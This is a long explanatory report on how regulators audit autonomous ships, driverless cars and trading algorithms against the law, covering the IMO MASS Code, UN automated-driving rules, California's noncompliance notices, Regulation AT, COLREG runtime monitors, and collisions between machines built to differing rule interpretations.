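| Outcome | Does the rule work in traffic? | Crashes, near misses and delays for everyone affected | Regulators and, in part, the public |

The legal audit needs the least equipment, since a lawyer and an engineer could do much of it with a printout of the machines' rules. It is also the hardest for outsiders to carry out, because companies rarely publish those rules.

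### What a ship's papers contain

Under the MASS Code, an autonomous ship should carry a safety certificate, which the flag State or a classification society issues after surveying the ship. IMO's model certificate has a box to tick for each goal-based chapter that the ship meets. An inspector in a foreign port can see from the certificate that a surveyor ticked "Safety of Navigation", but not which thresholds the surveyor accepted.

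The record attached to the certificate gives more detail, including the ship's main automated systems, its geographical and weather limits, and what the ship does if it exceeds them. It also shows which tasks people perform, which shore control centres may operate the ship, and where the flag State has authorised deviations from existing rules. But the model form has no field for the distance at which the ship starts to give way, or for the version of its collision-avoidance software.

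Surveyors provide some of the evidence for a conformance audit. They test the automated functions before the ship enters service, then check the functions and the operating records each year. The Code also calls for an extra survey after major modifications, such as software updates that may affect "compatibility, security and stability". An update that makes a ship turn a mile later might affect none of these, so it might not trigger a survey. The operator should also re-evaluate the concept of operations after software changes, but that document need not give the turning distance.

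The party seeking approval proposes which inspections its new systems need. It knows those systems best but also has an interest in keeping inspections short. The flag State needs its own experts to notice a missing test.

Ships must also keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct their operations, including automated decisions. They must store this data for at least 30 days, and the flag State and marine accident investigators can request it. This should work after a collision, when investigators start quickly and the Code calls for means of protecting the data on board. It works less well for near misses. If the skipper of a fishing boat complains in June about an autonomous ship that came too close in April, the log may no longer exist, and even if it does, the Code gives the skipper no right to see it.

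The Code requires "auditable and traceable" software, but the software only has to be traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it, so that someone is accountable for it. This is useful, but a legal auditor also needs to trace each threshold back to a rule in COLREG. Under another provision, methods, data sources and design documents should be transparent and auditable, mainly so that relevant personnel understand the technology.

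A flag State could fill the gap by asking the builder for a table that lists every COLREG duty, the conditions that represent it in the software, and the reason for each number in those conditions. This would not require an amendment, because the Code lets the authorities request documents beyond those it names.

### What a carmaker has to show

For driverless cars, the central document is the safety case. Under the UN texts of June 2026, an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews it, depending on the country, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). For example, part of a safety case might run:

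1. The company claims that its car overtakes cyclists safely.
2. It argues that the car always leaves 1.5 metres or waits.
3. Its evidence is 10,000 simulated overtakes and 200 on a test track.

An assessor can question whether 1.5 metres is enough, whether the simulated cyclists wobble like real ones, or whether 200 track tests are too few. But the assessor will find the mistake about the handlebars only by asking where the measurement starts, because the mistake is in a definition the argument relies on.

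Auditors also examine the company's safety management system, which is its procedures for finding hazards, approving software and responding to incidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told governments in March 2026 that the regulations rely more on this system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This is sensible for an authority with a small staff, which can't read millions of lines of code, but a company with excellent procedures can still choose a bad passing distance.

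The Netherlands wants to extend this approach to AI. In October 2026 it proposed a management system covering a company's training data, models and changes to them, so that AI products would not need special tests and model updates would not need re-approval (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). Updates would reach cars faster, but officials would depend more on the company's own records to learn when an update had changed how its cars drive.

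Under the draft global text, authorities may require demonstrations, audits or additional tests, according to Sidley. Manufacturers also have to show that their simulators and other test environments are credible (UN News, 2026).

A few confirmatory tests catch only frequent errors. If a car breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 relevant encounters, an authority that stages 50 of them has a 95% chance of seeing no violation. Such tests are better for checking whether the company's simulator predicts what the car does. If the simulator's predictions match, the authority has more reason to trust the thousands of simulated encounters that it can't repeat.

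It may also be unclear whom to audit. A supplier could sell the same driving system to several carmakers, and Britain has suggested that authorities might approve such a system separately from the car. They could then audit the supplier directly and avoid repeating the work for every model. But Britain also warned that information might be withheld and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

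### Monitoring after the sale

Carmakers have to report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities once their cars are on the road, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The cars also need a data storage system to support oversight, the same outlet reports in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). These reports and recordings provide evidence for the outcome audit, though mostly to officials.

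Serious crashes are too rare to reveal every bad threshold quickly, so the European Commission has been studying warning signs. Its researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test whether simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving. Given a random crash and a random normal drive, following distance would rank the crash as riskier about 88.3% of the time and the time left before a collision would do so about 83.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

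That is good enough for comparing fleets or software versions. It is less useful for judging a single trip, because normal drives vastly outnumber crashes, so most of the trips it flags would probably be harmless. The recordings also came from human drivers, and an automated car might crash for reasons neither measurement would predict, such as misreading a police officer's signal while keeping a perfect following distance.

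The United States has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, and publishes much of the data. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to continue the requirement for three years while reducing the reporting burden and focusing more on safety-critical information. Shorter reports would make serious cases easier to find. But small incidents can be the first sign of a bad rule, so leaving them out could delay its discovery.

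Crash counts mean little without the distance driven, the types of road and a fair comparison with human drivers. Companies hold most of this information. An outcome audit should also cover people missing from company records, such as a cyclist who falls while avoiding a driverless car that doesn't detect the fall. Hospitals and cycling groups may know more about those cases than the manufacturer.

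### Searching for violations

Outsiders who can run the software can test its compliance without reading its code. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) built LawBreaker, a program that looks for situations in which a driving system breaks traffic law. They wrote Chinese traffic laws in a formal language and used a simulator to test Apollo, the driving software that the Chinese company Baidu publishes.

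LawBreaker doesn't simply try random situations. It works roughly like this:

1. It runs a simulated journey and calculates how close the car came to breaking each rule.
2. It changes the scene, for example by moving another vehicle or altering the weather.
3. It keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a violation and repeats the process.

Suppose the rule is to stop before the line at a red light. If the car stops 3 metres short in one run and 1 metre short in the next, it obeys the law both times, but the second scene is more promising because the car came closer to a violation. LawBreaker also looks for different ways to break the same law, so that it doesn't keep finding the same error.

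LawBreaker found 14 kinds of violation by Apollo, and 173 of its test cases ended in accidents. The results show that testing only for safe arrival misses many violations, since a car can run a red light and arrive undamaged if nobody is coming. LawBreaker is designed to search for difficult scenes, so these numbers don't measure how often Apollo would break the law on an ordinary drive.

If the researchers translated the law incorrectly, some of the reported violations would be false. The method also needs a working copy of the software, which few companies give to outsiders. An authority could require a copy before granting approval and let independent laboratories search it for violations without publishing the code.

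### Monitoring ships during an encounter

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a formalised rule while a machine is operating. In *Staying on Spec* (August 2026), researchers from Berkeley and Trondheim tested one that detects when a COLREG encounter has begun and an evasive turn is needed. The monitor has to predict the other ship's position a few seconds ahead, which is uncertain because waves move the ship and its crew may change course.

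The researchers ran about 100 trials in a laboratory pool to measure how waves and other forces disturb a model ship. They put those disturbances into a simulator, generated 1,500 possible paths, and drew regions around the positions the ship might reach within 2.5 seconds. They then used another 1,500 simulated paths to confirm that the regions would contain at least 95% of new paths. During an encounter, the monitor checks the COLREG formula against the whole region. The autonomous ship turns if any position in the region would mean that an encounter requiring action has begun.

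They compared this monitor with two simpler ones, using a 1-metre model tugboat as the autonomous ship and a 2.6-metre drillship as the other vessel. Each monitor faced 40 encounters, about half of them in waves:

| What the monitor uses | Encounters detected | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the ships are closest | 39 of 40 | 1 |
| One predicted path | 35 of 40 | 5 |
| The whole region of possible positions | 40 of 40 | 0 |

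The evidence is fairly strong that a region works better than a single predicted path. The evidence for a difference between no collisions and one is weak, because even with none in 40 encounters, the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. The cautious monitor will sometimes order an unnecessary turn, which is a problem when the ship has a duty to hold its course.

The experiment didn't test errors in the ship's sensors. Cameras around the pool tracked both models very accurately, whereas a ship at sea relies on radar, its own cameras and radio reports. The monitor also doesn't check whether the ship completes its manoeuvre properly. Still, a coastguard could apply similar formulas to the positions that ships broadcast by radio. It could then spot a fleet that regularly turns late, and it wouldn't have to ask the builder for anything.

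### California's notices of noncompliance

Police do a simple kind of outside check when they watch the road and stop drivers who break the law. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped it but couldn't write a ticket, because state law had no procedure for ticketing a car without a driver.

Under California's Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. This part of the law did not take effect until 1 July 2026. The law also requires companies to give emergency services a telephone line to reach them and to direct their cars away from an area when officials ask.

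The statute doesn't attach a fine to the notice, but the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit. That matters much more to a company with thousands of cars than a fine of a few hundred dollars would, as Waymo found when it lost access to California's freeways in November. The statute is therefore less lenient than it looks compared with Texas, where the owner of the driving system counts as the operator for traffic law and can get a ticket.

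A notice can also correct more than a ticket can. A ticket for an illegal U-turn may improve one person's driving, but if a driverless car makes the turn because of a coded rule, every car with the same software may do it at the same junction, and one update can stop them all. An officer at the roadside can't tell whether the turn came from a rare failure to read a sign or from a rule that the engineers chose, so the department needs to ask.

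Sometimes the officer can't tell whether the software was driving. Cars with a steering wheel may switch between human and automated control, and the notice only makes sense when the software is driving. In October 2026, Japan proposed requirements for an exterior lamp that would show when the system is driving, partly to help enforcement. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents supported making the difference visible. Pedestrians and cyclists could then also report which system they had met.

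The great advantage of police enforcement over the audits described above is that officers compare the car's behaviour with the public law, not with the manufacturer's specification. However, officers see few violations, and they can't detect a threshold that causes trouble only in a rare combination of events.

### Should regulators see trading algorithms' source code?

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees US futures markets, including the one where the 2010 flash crash began. In 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). The rule would have required the firms it covered to keep their algorithms' source code and let the CFTC or the Department of Justice inspect it on request, as they could with ordinary business records.

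Supporters argued that investigators need the code to reconstruct a disruption. Order records show that an algorithm sold 35,000 contracts, but not necessarily what conditions would have made it stop. Firms can also change their code every day, so a regulator that asks months later may get a different version. Timothy Massad, the agency's chair, pointed out that the agency already handled sensitive information about traders.

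Trading firms replied that source code, unlike other records, contains the strategy itself. Someone who stole it could copy the strategy or trade against it, and hackers had already broken into other government agencies. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, also objected that the agency could already obtain code with a subpoena. A firm can challenge a subpoena in court before handing anything over, and the proposal would have removed that protection.

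In November 2016, the CFTC softened its proposal by requiring the commissioners to authorise each request, through either a subpoena or a "special call", an administrative demand for information. Giancarlo still objected, because a special call did not give its recipient the same chance as a subpoena to go to court first. He became the agency's chairman in 2017, and the proposal went no further. The CFTC withdrew it in June 2020 under his successor.

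In December 2020 the CFTC adopted principles instead. They require exchanges to have rules and controls that prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, and to notify the agency of significant ones. The CFTC can still subpoena code, but the principles impose no general duty on trading firms to preserve it for inspection.

Routine access would have created a valuable target for thieves, as the firms said, but this is a better argument against collecting the code than against preserving it. The CFTC could have required firms to keep dated copies on their own premises and disclose them only under a subpoena. That would have protected the firms' strategies while keeping evidence from being lost between a crash and the investigation.

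Inspectors can't always tell from source code how a machine will behave. The selling rule in the 2010 flash crash was short enough for an inspector to understand in a minute. But a trained model's behaviour comes mostly from millions of learned numbers, so reading the surrounding code reveals little about when the model will sell. An inspector would learn more by running the model on records of past market falls.

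### Audits against the maker's own reading of the law

An audit of a trained model or a hand-written program needs a standard, and the maker often supplies it. A carmaker, for example, reads the traffic code, writes a specification and tests its cars against that specification. If an assessor accepts the specification and checks only the test results, a car that breaks the law can get a perfect score.

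Tesla's software, for example, made rolling stops because its engineers intended it to, so a conformance audit would have passed it. The violation became obvious only when someone compared the specification with state laws that require a full stop.

The comparison is harder when laws are vaguer. Even the same researcher can draw the line between head-on and crossing encounters in different places. Krasowski and Althoff's 2021 formula put it at 5 degrees from the bow, while *Staying on Spec*, which Krasowski co-wrote, puts it at 10. A ship that holds its course for an oncoming vessel 7 degrees to port would pass an audit that uses 5 degrees but fail one that uses 10. A builder who uses the same number in both the ship and its monitor will never see the disagreement.

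Authorities could make the standard independent of the maker by writing the test criteria themselves, as a Chinese state institute has done for traffic-law compliance. The UN regulations leave more to the assessor. Their assessment section doesn't fully match their requirements, and Britain has asked whether it should be aligned with them, simplified or removed. Aligning it would be better, because a requirement that nobody knows how to check gives the maker's interpretation more weight.

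A second team could also formalise the law without seeing the maker's version. A program like LawBreaker could then search for encounters in which the two versions give different verdicts. If it found 40, a lawyer would have to judge those encounters instead of reading the whole specification. The handlebar mistake would probably show up quickly, because a second team would be unlikely to measure from the same wrong place.

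Independent teams can make the same mistake. Before the UK Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on COLREG's crossing rule, two careful teams in Britain would probably both have programmed the interpretation that the court rejected, so their programs would have agreed. Authorities therefore need to keep the legal reasoning behind each approved threshold, so that they can find every affected machine when a court changes the law.

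If companies published their interpretations of the rules, more people could check them. A company may have good reason to keep its yielding thresholds private, but it has little reason to hide the point from which its cars measure their distance to a bicycle. Any cyclist who read that definition could spot a mistake in it.

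## What happens when machines built to different rules meet?

Two autonomous ships can each pass an audit and still collide, because their programs may disagree about which of them must keep clear. COLREG's overtaking rule can produce this disagreement, even though it is one of the few COLREG steering rules to contain a number.

Under Rule 13, a ship is overtaking if it approaches another from more than 22.5 degrees abaft the other's beam. The beam is the direction at right angles to a ship's length, so the line lies 112.5 degrees from the bow. Suppose ship A is closing on ship B from behind and to the right:

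1. B's program measures A's direction as 115 degrees from B's bow. It treats A as overtaking, so B holds its course.
2. A's program calculates the same angle as 110 degrees. It treats the encounter as a crossing, in which B has to keep clear because A is on B's starboard side. A therefore holds its course too.

Both builders used the right number. Their programs get different results because B can read its own compass, while A has to estimate which way B is pointing. If A's program assumes that B points in the direction it is moving, a sideways current of 0.9 knots causes a five-degree error when B is moving at 10 knots.

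If A is travelling at 15 knots and B at 10, they will collide about 16 minutes after they are two nautical miles apart unless one manoeuvres. For much of that time, each program will wait for the other ship to act. COLREG lets a stand-on vessel manoeuvre once the other is clearly failing to keep clear, so the ships may still avoid a collision, but both could act late and at the same moment.

Builders can also disagree about the angle that defines overtaking. *Interaction between COLREG-compliant collision avoidance systems in a multiple MASS scenario* (Zaccone and Martelli, 2023) describes overtaking as an approach within 22.5 degrees of the stern, but COLREG's limit is 67.5 degrees. If Zaccone and Martelli programmed their test this way, their ships would classify any approach in the 45 degrees between the two limits, on either side, differently from a correctly programmed ship.

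### When is a program in doubt?

The official wording of Rule 13, reproduced on a training page titled *Rule 13*, requires a ship in any doubt about whether it is overtaking to assume that it is. According to an older version of the rule, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *overtaking situation* (1940), an overtaking ship can't always be certain of the angle by day. At night the lights help, because a ship behind the line sees only the other's sternlight.

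The instruction is well designed because it applies only to the ship that may be overtaking. If A is unsure, it keeps clear, and B can carry on as before. But A's program compares 110 with 112.5 and gets a definite answer, so an engineer has to define what counts as doubt.

Suppose A's estimates of the angle have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. A reading of 110 degrees then leaves about a 20% chance that A is really overtaking. The calculated chance never reaches zero, so "any doubt" can't be taken literally, and the builder has to choose a threshold. If the threshold is 5%, A will keep clear from about 107.6 degrees upwards, and if it is 1%, from about 105.5. An engineer who allows only for radar noise, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and forgets about currents will calculate a 0.6% chance for the same reading of 110, and A will hold its course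 under either threshold.

A builder could use the approach in *Staying on Spec*, where the monitor accounts for every position the other ship is reasonably likely to reach. A's program would then treat the case as doubtful whenever some of the likely angles fell on the overtaking side of the line.

A very wide margin can also cause problems. If the true angle is 106 degrees, the ships are crossing and B has to give way. If A is also keeping clear, it may slow down to let B go ahead while B turns to starboard to pass behind A, so each manoeuvre undoes the other.

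### Flag, port and coastal States

If A and B fly different flags, there may be no authority that has examined both programs. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) divides power over a ship among several States:

| | Where it has power | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Flag State | Wherever the ship sails, and almost exclusively on the high seas | Approve the design, certify the ship and set conditions |
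| Port State | In its ports | Inspect the ship, set conditions of entry or refuse it |
| Coastal State | In its territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast | Regulate traffic, but not usually the design or crewing of passing ships |

Suppose an autonomous ship registered in Liberia sails past Portugal on its way to Rotterdam. Liberia has accepted software that starts to give way at three miles. The Netherlands could let the ship into port only if it starts to give way at six miles or has a crew on board. Portugal has less power because foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them sail through its territorial sea if they don't threaten its peace, good order or security. Portugal can set traffic lanes, but it can't impose its own standards for design, equipment or crewing unless they give effect to generally accepted international ones.

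UNCLOS doesn't settle whether a give-way distance in software counts as traffic or design. If the master can change the distance from a menu, it looks like traffic, and Portugal has a good case for regulating it. If the distance comes from a trained model that the builder would have to retrain, it looks more like design. The MASS Code may not help Portugal either, because a voluntary code that took effect in July 2026 may not yet count as generally accepted.

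A coastal State could also dispute that the passage is innocent. Friedman points out that an autonomous ship's systems might unintentionally gather information that threatens the coastal State's security, or interfere with its communications. An autonomous ship needs cameras to keep a look-out, so a government that wanted to keep such ships away could use this argument against almost any of them.

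Lercher and colleagues note that COLREG's Rule 1(b) lets local authorities issue special rules that take precedence over the general ones. Their example is the US Inland Navigation Rules, which have special provisions for the Great Lakes. The inland overtaking rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), keeps COLREG's 22.5 degrees and its instruction about doubt. But other inland rules differ, so a ship's software has to switch rules when the ship crosses the boundary. Lercher and colleagues would handle this by placing the local rules above COLREG in the ship's priority order.

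### Who can allow a trial?

A builder can't fully test an autonomous ship without sending it to sea, so the MASS Code lets the flag State issue a provisional certificate before the full-scale tests. The ship's individual systems must first have passed their own tests, and the flag State must have accepted the results of any simulations.

The draft left some delegations unsure whether the flag State or the coastal State should issue these certificates, and IMO records a view expressed at the May 2026 session that the Code should specify this before adoption. Under the adopted text, the Administration, meaning the flag State, issues them and specifies the period and area of the tests.

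The section on provisional certificates doesn't mention the coastal State, even if the test area lies in its waters. But a ship that sails back and forth to test its software is probably not exercising innocent passage, which has to be continuous and expeditious. The coastal State could therefore refuse the trial or set its own conditions. IMO also accepts, in the resolution that adopted the Code, that governments may need additional safety measures within their own jurisdictions. A builder would be wise to get permission from both States. The flag State can judge the ship's design, but the coastal State knows the local traffic, and its fishing crews may be the ones at risk.

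A ship's certificate also lapses if the owner moves the ship to another flag State's register, and the new flag State should issue another only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies.

### Approved in one country, driving in another

Some governments accept one another's approvals of cars under a 1958 agreement. The manufacturer marks approved vehicles with an E and the number of the approving country, and every other government that applies the same UN regulation has to accept the approval.

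The 1998 agreement has no such mark. A government that votes for a global technical regulation must submit it to its own rule-making process, but may decide against adopting it. It can also adopt the regulation without accepting another country's approvals. The same driverless car could therefore need one approval for Germany and Japan, and a separate certification by its manufacturer for the United States.

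Neither agreement gives the car a single traffic code. Suppose the car drives from Strasbourg in France across the Rhine to Kehl in Germany and overtakes a cyclist on the bridge. In built-up areas, French law requires a gap of at least 1 metre and German law at least 1.5 metres. A car that starts to pass with a gap of 1.2 metres is obeying French law, but it breaks German law if it is still alongside the cyclist when it crosses the border in the middle of the river.

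The engineers could avoid this by using the larger gap on the whole bridge, which satisfies both laws. This works for most rules about distance and speed, but not for rules that contradict each other. Traffic drives on the left in Thailand and on the right in Laos, so a car travelling between them has to change sides at the same place as all the other cars.

The car also needs the second country's permission to drive itself there, even if another country has approved the vehicle.

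### One formal rule for every ship

The simplest remedy for incompatible machines would be to make every builder use the same formal rules. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) offers some support for this. It describes a simulated ship that follows COLREG, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, and reports tests in 4,049 critical scenarios. No ships collided in the scenarios where every ship ran the same model.

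Zaccone and Martelli got less reassuring results from two simulated ships with identical software. The ships exchanged no messages, and each replanned its route once a minute from the other's position, course and speed. They simulated each of six scenarios 2,000 times, and the ships stayed at least half a nautical mile apart in 91.7% to 98.8% of runs, depending on the scenario. The worst failure in an open-water crossing was trivial, with the ships 0.48 nautical miles apart. But in the worst overtaking runs, the ships came within about 20 metres of each other in a channel and 75 metres in open water, which means a near miss or a collision.

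They attribute the overtaking failures to the long time the ships spend side by side. They also deliberately set the safe distance at the low end of what seafarers accept, so the results are not estimates of how often real ships would fail. Still, two ships with the same rules can collide if neither knows what the other is about to do.

Different software makes ships harder to predict. In *COLREG 2*, Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) ran simulations with collision-avoidance programs from two developers, Wärtsilä and SEAMADE. They also varied the settings within a program, such as how long before the closest approach it should act, which ranged from 18 minutes down to 3. Two ships crossing at right angles at 15 knots each would be about 6.4 nautical miles apart if they acted at 18 minutes, and about 1 nautical mile apart if they acted at 3.

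The researchers concluded that autonomous ships may be hard to predict in traffic, and that ships under human control followed more orderly tracks. They simulated only a few situations, so their results don't show how often different programs would cause an accident. But both developers supported the project in kind and had no obvious reason to want such a result.

Weber and colleagues also found that the programs had no memory, so a program that classifies the encounter from scratch every minute can switch duties partway through overtaking, which Rule 13 forbids.

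They call for a common set of rules and algorithms. Common rules would help, but a common algorithm would repeat any mistake on every ship that used it, and officers on conventional ships wouldn't be running it. A and B already used the same number, 112.5 degrees, so agreeing on one wouldn't have helped them. Their builders needed to agree on how to estimate another ship's heading and how much margin to allow for uncertainty. Governments could settle both points much faster than they could write a complete formal version of COLREG.

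### Messages between ships

A and B could also resolve their disagreement by radio, which aircraft use to coordinate opposite manoeuvres. A would only have to report that it was treating the encounter as a crossing. B could reply that it measured 115 degrees, and a rule agreed beforehand would make A keep clear.

Encounters between several ships take more messages. In one four-ship simulation by Lercher and colleagues, it took 271 proposals to guarantee finding the best legal outcome, though their less reliable method averaged about 17.

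Ships will soon have a better radio for this. Amendments to the SOLAS treaty that take effect in 2028 cover a new VHF data exchange system alongside AIS, which ships already use to broadcast their identity and position. IMO's performance standard requires the new system to be able to authenticate AIS messages, which would make it harder to impersonate another ship. But ships would still need a common vocabulary. The MASS Code calls for interoperability in one sentence and doesn't specify a message format, and Zaccone and Martelli expect builders to use incompatible formats at first.

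Ships that can exchange messages still need common rules of conduct. A ship may meet a fishing boat without messaging equipment, or its own radio may fail. Builders therefore have to program a safe response to silence, because otherwise two ships could each wait for a message that never comes.

### Testing different makers' machines together

An authority could place two builders' programs in the same simulator and run encounters near the boundaries between rules, including one at 112.5 degrees. Builders wouldn't have to reveal their code. Weber and colleagues could run Wärtsilä's algorithm against SEAMADE's even though Wärtsilä didn't fully disclose it to them.

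The amount of testing rises quickly with the number of programs. Twenty programs make 190 different pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and updating one program means testing it against the other 19 again. An authority could reduce the work by testing each program against a few reference ships, but it might then miss a problem that arises only between two particular programs.

Researchers already use the Imazu problems, a set of benchmark ship encounters, as a common starting point. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) used scenarios adapted from them, and its simulated ship stayed more than 550 metres from the other ships. But results are hard to compare if each team adapts the problems differently. A fixed public set would solve this, but builders might then tune their ships to pass it, so an authority should keep some encounters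 secret.

Mutual recognition would spread the cost of such tests, because one country could run them and the others could accept the results. But it wouldn't by itself make the machines compatible. One authority could approve ships that act at six miles and another could approve ships that act at one, and each would have to admit the other's ships. Builders would also have a reason to apply to the most lenient authority. Mutual recognition is therefore much safer once governments have agreed on the tests.

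### Caution when the other machine's rule is unknown

A builder can program its machine to be cautious around others without waiting for any agreement. The Maritime Executive's *Autonomous Ships Can Use COLREGs Effectively* reports on a project by Rolls-Royce, the classification society Lloyd's Register and several others. The partners found that their navigation software avoided collisions effectively even when the crewed ships approaching it interpreted the rules differently. This is encouraging, but the finding comes from the developers, and officers on crewed ships can also adapt, which a second machine with different rules may not do.

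A cautious machine is slower, and other people can exploit its caution. At sea, caution can also break the law, because a stand-on vessel has to hold its course. Two cautious machines may also get in each other's way. If two driverless cars reach a narrow street from opposite ends and each waits for the other, neither moves. If both stop waiting after five seconds, they meet in the middle.

Engineers could fix this in cars by having each one wait a random time before trying again, so that one would usually start first. Ships have less room for trial and error, because a ship at 15 knots travels a quarter of a nautical mile each minute it waits. Rule 13 offers a better model, since it requires only one ship to act when in doubt.
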